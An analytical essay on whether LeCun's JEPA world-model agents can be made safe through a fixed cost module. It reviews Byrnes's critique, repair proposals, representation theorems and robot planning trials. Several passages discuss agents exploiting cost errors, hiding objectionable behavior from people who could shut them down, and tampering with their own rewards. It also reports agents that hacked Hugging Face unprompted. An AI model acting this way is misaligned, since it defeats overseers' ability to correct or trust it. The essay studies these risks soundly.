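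Byrnes also calls both problems adversarial, with the agent as the adversary. For the frozen score, he imagines an agent that enjoys films of happy people, starts making its own and discovers that certain textures produce extraordinarily high scores. For the critic, he imagines an agent that can invent new technology and so has a huge range of unprecedented plans to consider. If the critic badly underestimates the cost of one of them, the search will tend to pick it, and to the agent it would just look like a clever solution.

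Any planner that picks the plan with the lowest estimated cost can favor plans whose cost is underestimated, even if it samples plans at random. Suppose every plan has the same true cost, and the cost module's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of 10 estimates will be about 1.5 too low on average, and the lowest of 1,000 about 3.2 too low.

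Searching with a flawed score can still be worthwhile. If the plans in the example also differ in true quality, with the same standard deviation as the errors, then the plan that looks best out of 1,000 appears about 4.6 better than average and really is about 2.3 better, which is still much better than a random pick. Byrnes's worse result requires errors to grow faster than real improvements as plans become stranger, so that the lowest score mostly reflects error. That is plausible for a neural network far from its training data, but it isn't logically necessary, and how quickly it happens will vary from one detector to another.

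In the 2026 FAQ, Byrnes cites as evidence pictures that three researchers made in 2015 by searching for images that maximize an image classifier's output. They had to force neighboring pixels to be similar, because otherwise the images look like static. He also cites a program that evolved to play a version of tic-tac-toe on an infinite board and won by requesting moves so far away that its opponents crashed. The tic-tac-toe program shows that a very simple search can exploit a gap that its designer never noticed. The pictures are less directly relevant to a robot, which can't set pixels one at a time. A robot arm can bring about only the scenes that its movements allow, unless it controls a screen, as the film-making agent does. But a planner in LeCun's design scores predicted states, and a faulty predictor can produce states that no real scene would. This gives the search a third set of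 errors to exploit, and later simulator tests measure how much it exploits them.

The critic problem is somewhat smaller in LeCun's design than in the systems Byrnes usually discusses. Byrnes writes in the FAQ that in most agents that learn both a model and a critic, a part of the reward that has never been triggered has no influence on the agent's current goals. An agent that understood this could even delete that part before it was triggered. But LeCun's planner also applies the intrinsic cost directly to predicted states, so a term in that cost can affect a plan before it has been triggered. The critic's errors matter most beyond the planning horizon, where only the critic evaluates outcomes. Long-term consequences such as losing the trust of the staff would usually fall there.

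One way to limit both problems is to penalize plans that lead to unfamiliar situations. In 2023, Byrnes saw "a kernel of a promising research direction" in this approach, but feared that it would cripple the agent's ability to learn and to have new ideas. By 2026 he was predicting that people would be disappointed with the cautious agent and turn the penalty down until the problem returned. This prediction seems reasonable for an agent that is supposed to do original science, but much less convincing for a warehouse robot, whose owners don't need it to have new ideas. Byrnes also mentions that if researchers could interpret the trained critic well enough, they could get around both problems by checking directly what the agent is aiming for, without relying on a perfect intrinsic cost.

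### What LeCun's public defense answers

LeCun thinks that choosing actions by searching for a low cost makes an agent controllable, and that language models are hard to control because they don't do this. Byrnes thinks that this search is the main danger, and that today's language models are less dangerous in this respect because they mostly imitate human text.

LeCun made his most direct recent argument in Seoul on October 12, 2026. According to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, he accepted that users can jailbreak language models and that fine-tuning alone can't fully constrain them. He said an objective-driven system could evaluate safety constraints before acting, and that building one is technically difficult but engineering can solve it.

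A check before each action would be an advantage because it would give engineers a definite place to put a rule and a definite list of predicted states to apply it to. Byrnes grants a similar point in the comments on his critique. He says it matters that such an agent keeps its world model and its critic in separate places, even if each is a mess of a trillion numbers, because researchers know what each one does and how it is updated. But LeCun's argument concerns when the agent applies a constraint, while Byrnes's second and third premises concern what the constraint measures and whether the measurement holds up in new situations. LeCun doesn't offer a method for either in his reported remarks.

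LeCun answers the premise about seeking control mainly by saying that the agents in question don't exist. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, the Korean reporter 박 (2026) quotes him as saying that an AI takeover is science fiction and that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He also said that AI develops gradually across many fields, so a vastly superior system won't appear suddenly. The remark about current systems doesn't contradict Byrnes, whose argument is about agents that can invent technology and plan around people. The claim about gradual progress matters more, because if it is right, engineers will see weak versions of the problem before strong ones.

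LeCun expects engineers to use that time as they do in aviation. He said in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. In another talk, according to dig.watch's summary *Steering the future of AI*, he compared the risk with that of airplanes, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. In both talks, he claims that designers can find faults, fix them and test again, so they don't need a perfect objective at the start.

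Byrnes has two replies to this. First, a sufficiently capable agent, unlike an aircraft, would foresee that people might shut it down or change it, and would hide the behavior they would object to. Second, even if weaker agents misbehave in plain view, he doubts that engineers will know how to fix them. When a game-playing program cheats, its designers patch the loophole and run it again. The program still tries to win by any means, but it is harmless because it can't affect anything outside the game. Byrnes calls this a control solution, as opposed to an alignment solution, which would give the agent good intentions. He argues that researchers have had decades of experience with agents that exploit their objectives and still have no general way to write objectives that can't be exploited.

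I think the second reply proves less than Byrnes wants.

Decades of patching loopholes in cost functions haven't produced a general method, but a long list of patches may be enough for a robot with a narrow job. The lack of a general method matters most for agents that can do almost anything, because the list of loopholes has no obvious end.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone directing them to. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun considers such incidents "totally preventable" and blames leaky, badly designed sandboxes. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. The agents weren't built to LeCun's design, so the incident is poor evidence for or against it. But an agent that does exactly what people asked, and causes harm that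 the request failed to rule out, is a fair example of the specification problem. LeCun's remedy here is better containment, which Byrnes would count as control. Containment could limit the damage from a bad objective, but it wouldn't improve the objective.

Byrnes and LeCun disagree less about the overall odds of success than the tone of their debate suggests. Byrnes compares building such agents to space travel, which is terrifying but can be worth doing for people who understand how it goes wrong. He says his argument doesn't show that the approach is "guaranteed-fatal", and he thinks a solution probably exists. He wants researchers to find it before they make these agents more capable, while LeCun expects to find it as the agents are developed.

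### Attempts to repair the cost module

Roman Leventov's *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) takes an intermediate position on H-JEPA, the hierarchical version of LeCun's architecture. Leventov thinks an agent torn between social and selfish motives might be safer than a perfectly obedient one, which would be dangerous in the wrong hands. He proposes an "Altruism Controller" that tracks how much the social and instrumental terms contribute to each plan. Saving power may reasonably dominate when a robot decides how to move its arm, but the social terms should usually dominate when it plans a whole day around people. If battery charge suddenly accounts for most of a day's plan, the controller makes the agent reconsider the plan at a higher level or has the configurator adjust the agent.

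This would probably catch the robot that takes the key to the charging room, but it wouldn't catch the heroin plan, which scores extremely well on the social terms. The controller relies on the same detectors as the cost, so it can detect an odd balance between them but not an error in one of them. Leventov says that the controller could fail, and that even the "immutable" intrinsic cost isn't safe if the agent can tamper with itself.

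To address the generalization problems, Leventov suggested adding many more critics, each trained to judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, epistemology, physics or game theory. He admitted that people disagree about several of these subjects and that he wasn't sure a network could learn them from examples. Byrnes replied that disagreement wasn't the main obstacle, because he wouldn't know what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted. Leventov then proposed training the agent on the output of an "exemplary actor" based on a language model. This proposal is more concrete, but it requires a language model whose plans are already good enough to copy, so it moves the specification problem into that model.

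Byrnes's later work includes a sketch that resembles LeCun's guardrails. An agent would score each plan on whether it achieves the task and on whether people remain in control throughout, then combine the two scores. A cost computed only on the final state would not penalize a plan that took control away from people and returned it much later. LeCun's guardrails could, because they apply to the whole predicted path, but they would still need a detector for human control, which seems at least as hard to build as one for joy.

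Byrnes also considers stopping the critic's training early, before it learns to exploit errors in the intrinsic cost. What the agent wants would then depend heavily on what it happened to experience first, and he doesn't know how to get the benefit without this drawback. His main hope is the human brain, where innate drives sometimes produce compassion. He guesses that the brain's equivalent of the intrinsic cost would fill hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but nobody knows what those lines are. If he is right about the length, people might one day be able to read a good intrinsic cost, though its inputs would still come from learned networks.

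Arguments like these can rule out a particular cost. The heroin example is enough to reject the five-question score as a complete account of human welfare, without an experiment. Such arguments can also show that a planner will favor plans whose costs it underestimates, but not how large those errors are in a trained robot, how far the robot has to search before they outweigh the real improvements, or whether a better detector would keep them small. The lack of a convincing proposal doesn't show that one is impossible, but it does mean that a claim of safety by construction needs more support than the fact that the architecture has a place for guardrails.

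## Whether a fixed cost keeps its meaning over a learned representation

LeCun's proposal makes the intrinsic cost immutable but lets the encoder keep learning, so the same formula can start to measure something else as the representation changes.

In the discussion of Byrnes's 2023 critique, Byrnes asked how an immutable cost could work if self-supervised learning kept changing the latent states it takes as input. Leventov replied that mutability is a matter of degree. An "immutable" module is one that engineers update very slowly, between versions of the agent, and they could update the other modules more slowly too. The critics, the interpretability tools and people's own understanding of the agent could then keep up with changes in its world model. Leventov thought the highest levels of the model might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time. That would give people time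 to notice a shift in meaning, but they would still need to know what to check, and the agent would lose much of its ability to learn on its own.

### A quarter turn that reverses a cost

Suppose latent states have two coordinates. The encoder represents danger as (1, 0) and safety as (0, 1), and the hard-wired cost is the first coordinate. Engineers then retrain the encoder and predictor, and the new latent space happens to be the old one rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (y, −x).

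| | Danger, before | Safety, before | Danger, after | Safety, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Hard-wired cost: first coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared distance to a photograph of safety | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If retraining rotates the encoder's representation while the cost stays fixed, the planner can start to choose dangerous states. The training loss doesn't reveal the problem, because rotation preserves every distance, so the squared error stays the same if the predictor rotates along with the encoder.

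Goal-image energy stays the same after the rotation because the encoder embeds the photograph again. If the robot had stored the old embedding of the goal, the safe state would now have a cost of 2. Stretching the space can change the planner's choice even when the encoder embeds the same photograph again. Suppose the goal is at (0, 0), one plan ends at (1, 0) and another ends at (0, 2). The squared distances are 1 and 4, so the planner chooses the first plan. If retraining triples the first coordinate, the squared distances become 9 and 4, and the planner chooses the second plan.

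Slower changes don't remove the problem. If each new version rotates the space by 10 degrees, danger still costs more than safety after four versions (0.77 against 0.64), but less after the fifth. Leventov's slow schedule would help only if someone measured the costs of known dangerous and safe states after every update.

### Ways to hold the meaning in place

Engineers could compute the cost from raw sensors, whose readings don't depend on the encoder. A force sensor on a joint, for example, reports newtons however the encoder changes. But a planner needs the cost of future states, which no sensor can measure. The world model would have to predict the sensor's reading, which requires adding another trained output to the latent state. Raw sensors are therefore good for an emergency stop but don't solve the problem for planning. They also restrict the objective to what sensors can measure.

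Freezing the encoder, as DINO-WM does, keeps its coordinates fixed while the predictor continues to learn. But the robot then can't learn to recognize a hazard that the encoder doesn't distinguish, and engineers can't install a better encoder without redoing the cost terms. Freezing also doesn't correct any mistake the engineers made about what the coordinates represent.

Another option is to keep a set of labeled images and refit the detector whenever the encoder changes. In the example, two labeled images are enough to determine that the new cost should be minus the second coordinate. The formula now changes with the encoder, and the immutable part of the objective is the labeled images and the fitting procedure. People can inspect the images but can't tell from them how the detector will score an unfamiliar scene.

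Engineers could also decode the latent state into physical quantities and write the cost in those. A rule that keeps the gripper 10 centimeters from a hand is easy to read and contains no reference to the encoder. The decoder still needs refitting after each change to the encoder, and the rule can use only quantities that someone chose to decode. This approach works much better for distances and angles than for joy. Neither refitting nor decoding can help if the new encoder has dropped the information.

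### Objectives that refer to a changing model

Theorists discussed this problem long before the first JEPA. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to states of its own model of the world. If the agent replaces that model, its goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might want to keep a region at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what its goal refers to.

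De Blanc's solution maps the states of the new model to those of the old one and gives each new state the value of the old state it corresponds to. The map depends only on how the models respond to actions and what the agent's sensors show in each, not on how either model labels its states. A search program adjusts this map and a second one in the opposite direction until each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible.

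In the test case, an agent's goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor, and its model of the corridor is revised from four squares to five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and split the new middle square about equally between the old second and third squares. The translated goal gives full value to the right end and none to any other square, as most people would expect. A goal in the middle is harder to translate. If the goal had been the third of the four squares, the same map would give a value of 1 to the new fourth square and about 0.5 to the new third, and it isn't clear that anyone would have intended that.

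This method would handle the quarter turn, as long as danger and safety produce different sensor readings or respond differently to actions. But it works only for models with a finite list of states, and de Blanc says that it is too slow for large ones. It wouldn't work unmodified on LeWorldModel, whose latent state has 192 continuous coordinates.

De Blanc also considers defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which would never need translating, but rejects the idea because designers care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent might try to manipulate it.

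*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) examines that risk using a "delusion box", a device from earlier papers that lets an agent alter its own observations. Those papers argued that an agent rewarded through its observations will choose to use the box. Hibbard's agent instead learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the model's internal variables.

In one example, the environment has three true-or-false variables. The agent can observe two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. The variables follow a pattern that breaks about 1% of the time, so the agent has to keep observing the first two to estimate the third. The delusion box would hide them, so the agent does not use it. Hibbard notes that this incentive disappears if the environment is deterministic, because an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe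 the variables.

LeCun's cost module has a similar advantage, since it also scores the states of a learned model. The two designs differ in how the objective refers to the model. Hibbard's designer has to specify the objective before the model exists, so the designer writes a description, such as "the environment variable that is not observed", instead of a formula over particular coordinates. The agent looks for a match once it has learned the model. A description like this would still work after the quarter turn, but it can also match nothing or several variables, and the match may change as the agent learns more. For realistic objectives, such as a named person's health, Hibbard assumes that the agent comes with an algorithm for finding the match. That algorithm would work much like Byrnes's imagined detector for joy, so it would have the same problem judging unfamiliar situations.

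John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) adds another model, the one in a person's head. People care about things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. They want the stranger to be happy, not just to seem happy. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in an AI's model of it, corresponds to what a person cares about. Sometimes nothing does, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts.

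Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what people want by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank worlds with visible mass graves low, but they overlook killings that the pictures don't show. The AI concludes that people want atrocities kept out of the news. A goal photograph has the same weakness on a smaller scale. A picture of a tidy kitchen counter doesn't show whether the robot put the knives in a drawer or threw them away.

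When a reader objected that a very capable AI would understand what people mean by their words, Wentworth answered that someone still has to build the AI to act on what they mean. But *The Pointers Problem* also gives a reason for hope. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern useful for prediction, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognize it. If that holds for most of what people care about, good predictive models should learn many of the same variables, and a cost term would have something stable to refer to.

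### When training recovers the true variables

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove a result of this kind for one type of JEPA. LeJEPA is a training method that pulls the embeddings of related observations together and pushes the whole set of embeddings toward a Gaussian distribution that is equally wide in every direction. LeWorldModel uses the same regularizer. The theorem concerns a world with N hidden variables z, such as positions or joint angles, which an unknown process turns into images. The variables are independent and Gaussian, and they change between observations according to

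z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is new Gaussian noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much carries over. An encoder with N outputs reaches the lowest possible loss exactly when its embedding equals Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

The proof separates each output of the encoder into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. If ρ is 0.9, the correlation between one observation and the next is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic part and about 0.73 for the cubic part. Any nonlinear part therefore makes related embeddings harder to match, so the best encoder is linear in the true variables.

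This result is better for goal-image energy than for hard-wired cost terms. Q could be any rotation or reflection. All of these preserve distances, but two perfect training runs could still differ by the quarter turn that swapped danger and safety. Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning with the embedding gives the same plans as planning with the true variables, as long as no rotation or reflection of the state changes the cost. A cost equal to the first coordinate doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the distance to a fixed point. The distance to a goal image still works because the encoder applies the same rotation or reflection to the goal and the state.

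The theorem also suggests that refitting a detector could require little labeled data. If the embedding differs from the true variables only by Q, N labeled states that point in independent directions are enough to determine Q. An engineer could write a cost in terms of the true variables and convert it for each new encoder.

The guarantee depends on the hidden variables being Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that no other distribution gives it when the variables are independent, the noise is additive and the statistics stay the same over time. They also prove that small departures from perfect training cause only small errors. In simulations with Gaussian data, they could read the true variables from the embedding almost perfectly, even when there were 2,048 of them.

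The results were much worse for a simulated two-joint robot arm whose movements came from a trained policy. A linear function of the joint angles explained at most about 50% of the variation in the embedding, compared with up to 95% when the angles were drawn from a Gaussian process. The individual angles were easier to recover, and in the best of the policy runs a linear readout of the embedding explained about 80% of the variation in each. A detector for joint angle might therefore work fairly well on an embedding whose distances are badly distorted.

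The policy data violated several of the theorem's assumptions, so this test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the non-Gaussian distribution. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data with a near-random walk. That is easy in a simulator, but near stoves and people it would involve the dangerous trials that LeCun hoped to avoid by planning with a model.

### How training error affects plans

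Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, study how imperfect training affects planning toward a goal observation. They define regret as the probability that the best possible plan reaches the goal, minus the probability that the plan chosen in latent space does. For a plan of T steps, they prove that the average regret is at most

2Tc√R

Here R measures training error for the action that the model predicts worst, and c depends on how common the goal observations are compared with the starting ones. Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when R is small. If c is 1, for example, R must be below 0.01 for a plan of 5 steps and below 0.0004 for a plan of 25.

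The proof needs strong assumptions. It uses a penalty against collapse that is easier to analyze than the ones in most JEPAs, and it gives every embedding a length of 1. It also assumes that, averaged over goals, no action makes the goal observation more common than another does. For plans of more than one step, the current observation and the action must completely determine the next observation. Cui and colleagues say that real physical systems behave this way, but a single camera frame doesn't show how fast a ball is rolling or what is behind a door. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the main argument for JEPAs, that much of what a camera sees is unpredictable.

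The theory explains why embedding size matters. A small embedding takes less data to learn, but it may discard information about the effects of actions. Cui and colleagues tested a related idea by giving DINO-WM features from more than one layer of its encoder. On the block-pushing task Push-T, DINO-WM succeeded in 64.0% of trials at the shortest horizon with features from layer 12 alone. Adding features from layer 3 raised this to 77.3%, while adding a second copy of layer 12 raised it only to 68.0%. Layer 12 had probably lost useful information that layer 3 still contained.

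Low regret means the planner is good at reaching the observation it was given. It doesn't show that the photograph captured what the person wanted, and the theorem doesn't cover hard-wired costs for things like heat or force.

### What trained encoders leave out

An encoder can avoid collapse and still omit something the task depends on. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* calls this physical representation laziness. Its main example is a simulated scene with a white ball that bounces around by itself and a red ball that moves only when the agent acts on it. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one, so it needs to know where both balls are.

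Zhu and three colleagues trained LeWorldModel on this scene with its usual regularizer, then checked across pairs of frames whether the distance between the embeddings increased with the distance between a ball's two positions. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red ball. Two frames with the red ball in very different places could be as close in latent space as two frames with it in the same place, which makes the distance to a goal photograph almost useless.

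To fix this, they added a small network during training that had to predict features of every ball's bounding box from the latent state. The table compares the two versions in separate runs with one, three and six balls that move by themselves. A four-step plan succeeded if it brought the red ball within one pixel of the target.

| Self-moving balls | Red-ball correlation, original | Red-ball correlation, with added network | Success, original | Success, with added network |
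|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.010 | 0.431 | 1.1% | 92.4% |
| 3 | −0.004 | 0.405 | 2.7% | 81.2% |
| 6 | 0.017 | 0.380 | 1.9% | 67.2% |

These are large effects, but on four more familiar tasks the added network raised success by only 2 to 5 percentage points. In the scene with one white ball, it lowered the correlation for that ball from 0.423 to 0.325. To use the method, someone must list the important objects in advance, and Zhu and colleagues took the bounding boxes directly from the simulator. They didn't test it on a real robot.

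An encoder may still hold the information when the correlation is near zero. For example, it could represent the red ball's position accurately in a coordinate with very small values, which would hardly affect the distance between embeddings. Zhu and colleagues' own results show that the measure can mislead. The original model succeeded 66.4% of the time on a task where a robot arm moves a cube, even though its correlation was only 0.020.

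Probing is a more direct test. Researchers freeze the encoder and train a linear function or a small network, called a probe, to read a known physical quantity from the latent state. If a linear probe reads the quantity accurately, a simple cost term could use it too. If only the small network does, the latent state contains the quantity but mixes it with other information in a way that a linear function can't separate.

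Position is usually easy to recover from latent states, but changes in position can be harder. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) tested encoders on Two-Room, a simulated task in which an agent moves between two rooms. For an encoder from an earlier method, Sub-JEPA, position estimates from a linear probe had a correlation of 0.907 with the true values, and those from a small network had a correlation of 0.997. When the probes estimated the agent's movement from the difference between two successive latent states, the correlations fell to 0.674 and 0.928. Delta-JEPA's own encoder, trained to make actions recoverable from such differences, scored above 0.99 on both tests. A cost term for speed could therefore fail even when position can be recovered accurately.

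Rotation is a more persistent problem. On the cube task, Maes and colleagues found that probes had trouble recovering the block's orientation from LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and the older PLDM. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) matched or beat LeWorldModel on most properties in Push-T but did slightly worse on the block's angle under a linear probe. In the newest comparison, *LiND-JEPA* (2026) improved on LeWorldModel for the agent's position in Two-Room and for six of eight properties on the cube task. A rule to keep a cup upright would depend on orientation, which these encoders seem to represent least well.

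Failed probes also need careful interpretation, because many probes first average the embedding over the whole image, which can hide where things are. For that reason, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) tests V-JEPA 2 at every layer and adds probes that keep the image patches separate.

A planner may use information poorly even when a probe can decode it. In Two-Room, Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel did at least as well as PLDM on every probe but was worse at planning. They suggest that the predictor or the planning procedure was responsible. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) cites a related result for JEPA-x, where training on the true state made that state easier to decode but didn't improve the model's forecasts.

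A planner applies its cost to predicted states, but most probes test the embeddings of real frames. Assran and colleagues compared the two by training a decoder to turn V-JEPA 2's latent states into images. Images decoded from the embeddings of real frames showed the parts of the scene that the robot needed. Those decoded from predicted states correctly showed a cup moving with the closed gripper and staying still when the gripper was open, but by the last frame the predicted cup was slightly lower than the real one. A cost term for the cup's height would have included that error even if the encoder represented height perfectly.

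## Robot trials of planning toward a goal image

Engineers have steered robots by comparing a camera image with a target since at least the 1970s, a technique called visual servoing. Planning with a learned model came much later. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) place their planner in a line of work that includes visual foresight, which Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. A robot using visual foresight predicts what its camera would show after different action sequences and uses those predictions to search for a good sequence.

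DINO-WM (2024) made this comparison between embeddings instead of pixels. Its encoder is a frozen copy of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network from Meta. Zhou and colleagues trained only the predictor, which has about 20 million parameters, on recorded trajectories and tested the planner in simulators.

Such a planner can struggle with objects that were not in its training data. Yin, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Four Logged Interactions for Control of New Shapes*, trained DINO-WM on 20,000 simulated trajectories of a disk pushing blocks of four shapes. It brought those shapes to the goal pose in 31% of episodes and three new shapes in 19%. The planner received a new image of the scene only once every 25 actions, which makes the task harder than usual. In decoded predictions, a new block kept at least 94% of its area as long as the disk didn't touch it, but once the disk was pushing it,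 the area fell to 76% after one prediction step and 64% after five. The decoder may have added to this loss. But if the latent state had also lost part of the block, the planner was comparing the goal with an impossible scene, which may be why it did worse on the new shapes.

### V-JEPA 2-AC and its energy

V-JEPA 2-AC (June 2025) used this kind of planning to control real robot arms in unfamiliar rooms. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the embeddings of the hidden parts. This stage used no robot actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control.

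The roughly 23,000 robot recordings, which include failures, had no labels for what the operator was trying to do or whether it had worked. Each frame came with seven numbers giving the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the opening of its gripper, and the change in these numbers from one frame to the next served as the action. The training loss added the error of one-step predictions to the error of a two-step rollout, so the predictor had a little practice at working from its own output.

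To plan, the robot encodes a goal photograph as z_g and looks for the actions that minimize

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where z is the embedding of the current frame, s is the current state of the robot's hand, and P is the latent state that the predictor computes for T steps ahead. The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences, or L1 distance. The formula has no term for the cup or the gripper. It treats a patch of bare table the same way as a patch that contains the cup, so how much each one matters depends on how strongly the encoder responds to changes there.

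In the reported trials, the planner looked only one step ahead, choosing the action it predicted would make the scene look most like the goal photograph. It searched with the cross-entropy method, sampling 800 candidate actions in each of 10 rounds. Evaluating these 8,000 candidates took 16 seconds on one graphics card.

### Results in two labs

Assran and colleagues ran the same model on Franka arms in two labs that do not appear in Droid, using one ordinary camera in each lab. They ran each task 10 times per lab, varying the object positions and starting poses.

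Assran and colleagues compared it with two other systems, Octo and Cosmos. Octo is a policy network that imitates demonstrations. It had already been trained on over a million robot trajectories, and they trained it further on all of Droid with goal images. Cosmos is a video generator. They trained it on Droid too, then used it as a world model and planned with the same method. The table gives success rates in percent.

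| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Octo, average of both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup | 70 | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Reach while holding a cup | 90 | 60 | 15 | – |
| Reach while holding a box | 80 | 70 | 70 | – |
| Pick and place a cup | 80 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| Pick and place a box | 80 | 50 | 10 | 0 |

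The advantage over Octo is large on most of the tasks that involve an object, but the absolute success rates are less certain. The robot grasped the cup in 13 of 20 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 82%. It also placed the box far more often (13 of 20) than it grasped it in the separate grasping task (5 of 20), although placing would normally require a grasp. The tasks used different goal images and time limits, so the rates are not a simple ranking of difficulty.

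Cosmos needed 4 minutes to choose an action, even with 80 samples per round, a tenth of what V-JEPA 2-AC used. This smaller search could account for some of the difference in success. At these speeds, planning an 18-step pick-and-place trial would take about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 with Cosmos. However, plans from Cosmos are easier to check because, as Wang and colleagues point out, people can inspect the frames that a video model predicts, whereas a JEPA predicts abstract embeddings.

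### A picture of the energy

Assran and colleagues also plotted the energy of possible hand movements in one reaching task, varying the movement along two horizontal axes and holding the hand's height fixed. The true move to the goal was 10 centimeters along one axis, or −0.1 in the plot's units. The lowest energy was at about −0.05 on that axis.

The minimum was therefore in the right direction but at about half the right distance. They take this as evidence that the model has learned reasonably well what actions do, and note that the surface is smooth and bowl-shaped near the minimum, which should make the search easier. Replanning makes the error in distance fairly harmless. If every move covered half of the remaining distance, the hand would be 2.5 centimeters from the goal after two moves. In the three reaching runs they plotted, the hand came closer with each move and got to within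 4 centimeters of the goal.

This plot is the closest thing in the trials to a direct check of which action minimizes the objective. It covers two dimensions of one move through open space, where the correct action was known in advance. Even there, the minimum was not at the action the designers would have chosen. Nobody can make the same plot for a whole pick-and-place task, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

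### What people supplied

The model had no training data from either lab, but people made several choices that helped it succeed, most importantly the goal photographs. Reaching and grasping needed one each. For pick-and-place, Assran and colleagues supplied three, showing the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner worked toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4.

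A planner that looks only one move ahead needs subgoals. When the cup is on the left of the table and the photograph shows it on the right, the arm has to go left first, which may make the scene look less like the photograph. With reaching the cup as the first subgoal, moving left brings the arm closer to its current goal. In LeCun's proposal the configurator sets the subgoals, but in these trials people chose them and the planner switched between them on a fixed timetable.

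The schedule for switching goal images was also part of the objective, although it does not appear in the energy. If the gripper misses the cup during the first four steps, the target still changes to the second image, which shows both the arm and the cup on the right. Moving the empty gripper to the right would make the arm match that image, so it would probably lower the energy. Someone trying to understand why the robot had abandoned the cup would have to look at the schedule.

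Assran and colleagues also limited the size of each move. They describe the limit as an L1 ball of radius 0.075, with a maximum displacement of about 13 centimeters. Those two figures are inconsistent, but a limit of 7.5 centimeters along each of three axes would allow a move of about 13 centimeters, and Yin, Ou and colleagues describe the limit that way. They set the limit for accuracy, since large moves were rare in the training data. It also prevents the robot from making a sudden lunge, however low the energy the model assigns to it. But it restricts only single moves, and 18 of them could cover more than 2 meters.

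Assran and colleagues tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked for all their experiments. The position matters because the model receives actions as movements along fixed axes and has to infer the direction of those axes from the image. The robot's base, which would show their direction, is often out of view. A badly placed camera can therefore make the wrong action minimize the energy, even if the goal photograph and the energy formula are the same.

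The paper lists three limitations. The first is the dependence on the camera. The second is the difficulty of long plans, which tasks such as pick-and-place need when no subgoals are given. Prediction errors accumulate over a long plan, and the search has to cover many more action sequences. The third is that people may find it more natural in everyday use to give instructions in words than to supply photographs.

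### Later trials

Yin, Ou and colleagues ran the public V-JEPA 2-AC model on a Franka arm in another lab. It reached the target in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 20 of 20 in the original trials, and grasped a cup in 4 of 10, compared with 13 of 20. Their camera was on the front right of the arm, so they mirrored its images and reversed the sideways actions to imitate Droid's left-hand camera. The lower rates could be due to chance, since there were so few trials, or to the camera setup or a real difference between labs.

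They also tested Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model that reads text and images, on the same tasks. After practicing on seven photographs of the arm, it wrote movement commands directly, without using an energy or a search. It succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, compared with 11 for V-JEPA 2-AC, so an explicit objective evidently isn't necessary for this level of performance. The advantage of V-JEPA 2-AC is that people can compute an energy for any proposed action.

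Other groups have tried to do without the human subgoals. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes HWM, a planner whose second world model works on a longer time scale and proposes subgoals to the first. The robot gets a single photograph of the finished task. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*, report that HWM raised success at pick-and-place from 0% to 70% for a cup, and that the rate for a box was 60%. These rates are close to the 80% and 65% that V-JEPA 2-AC achieved with three photographs. The labs and training data differ, but the drop to zero without subgoals suggests that the people who supplied them in 2025 did an essential part of the planning.

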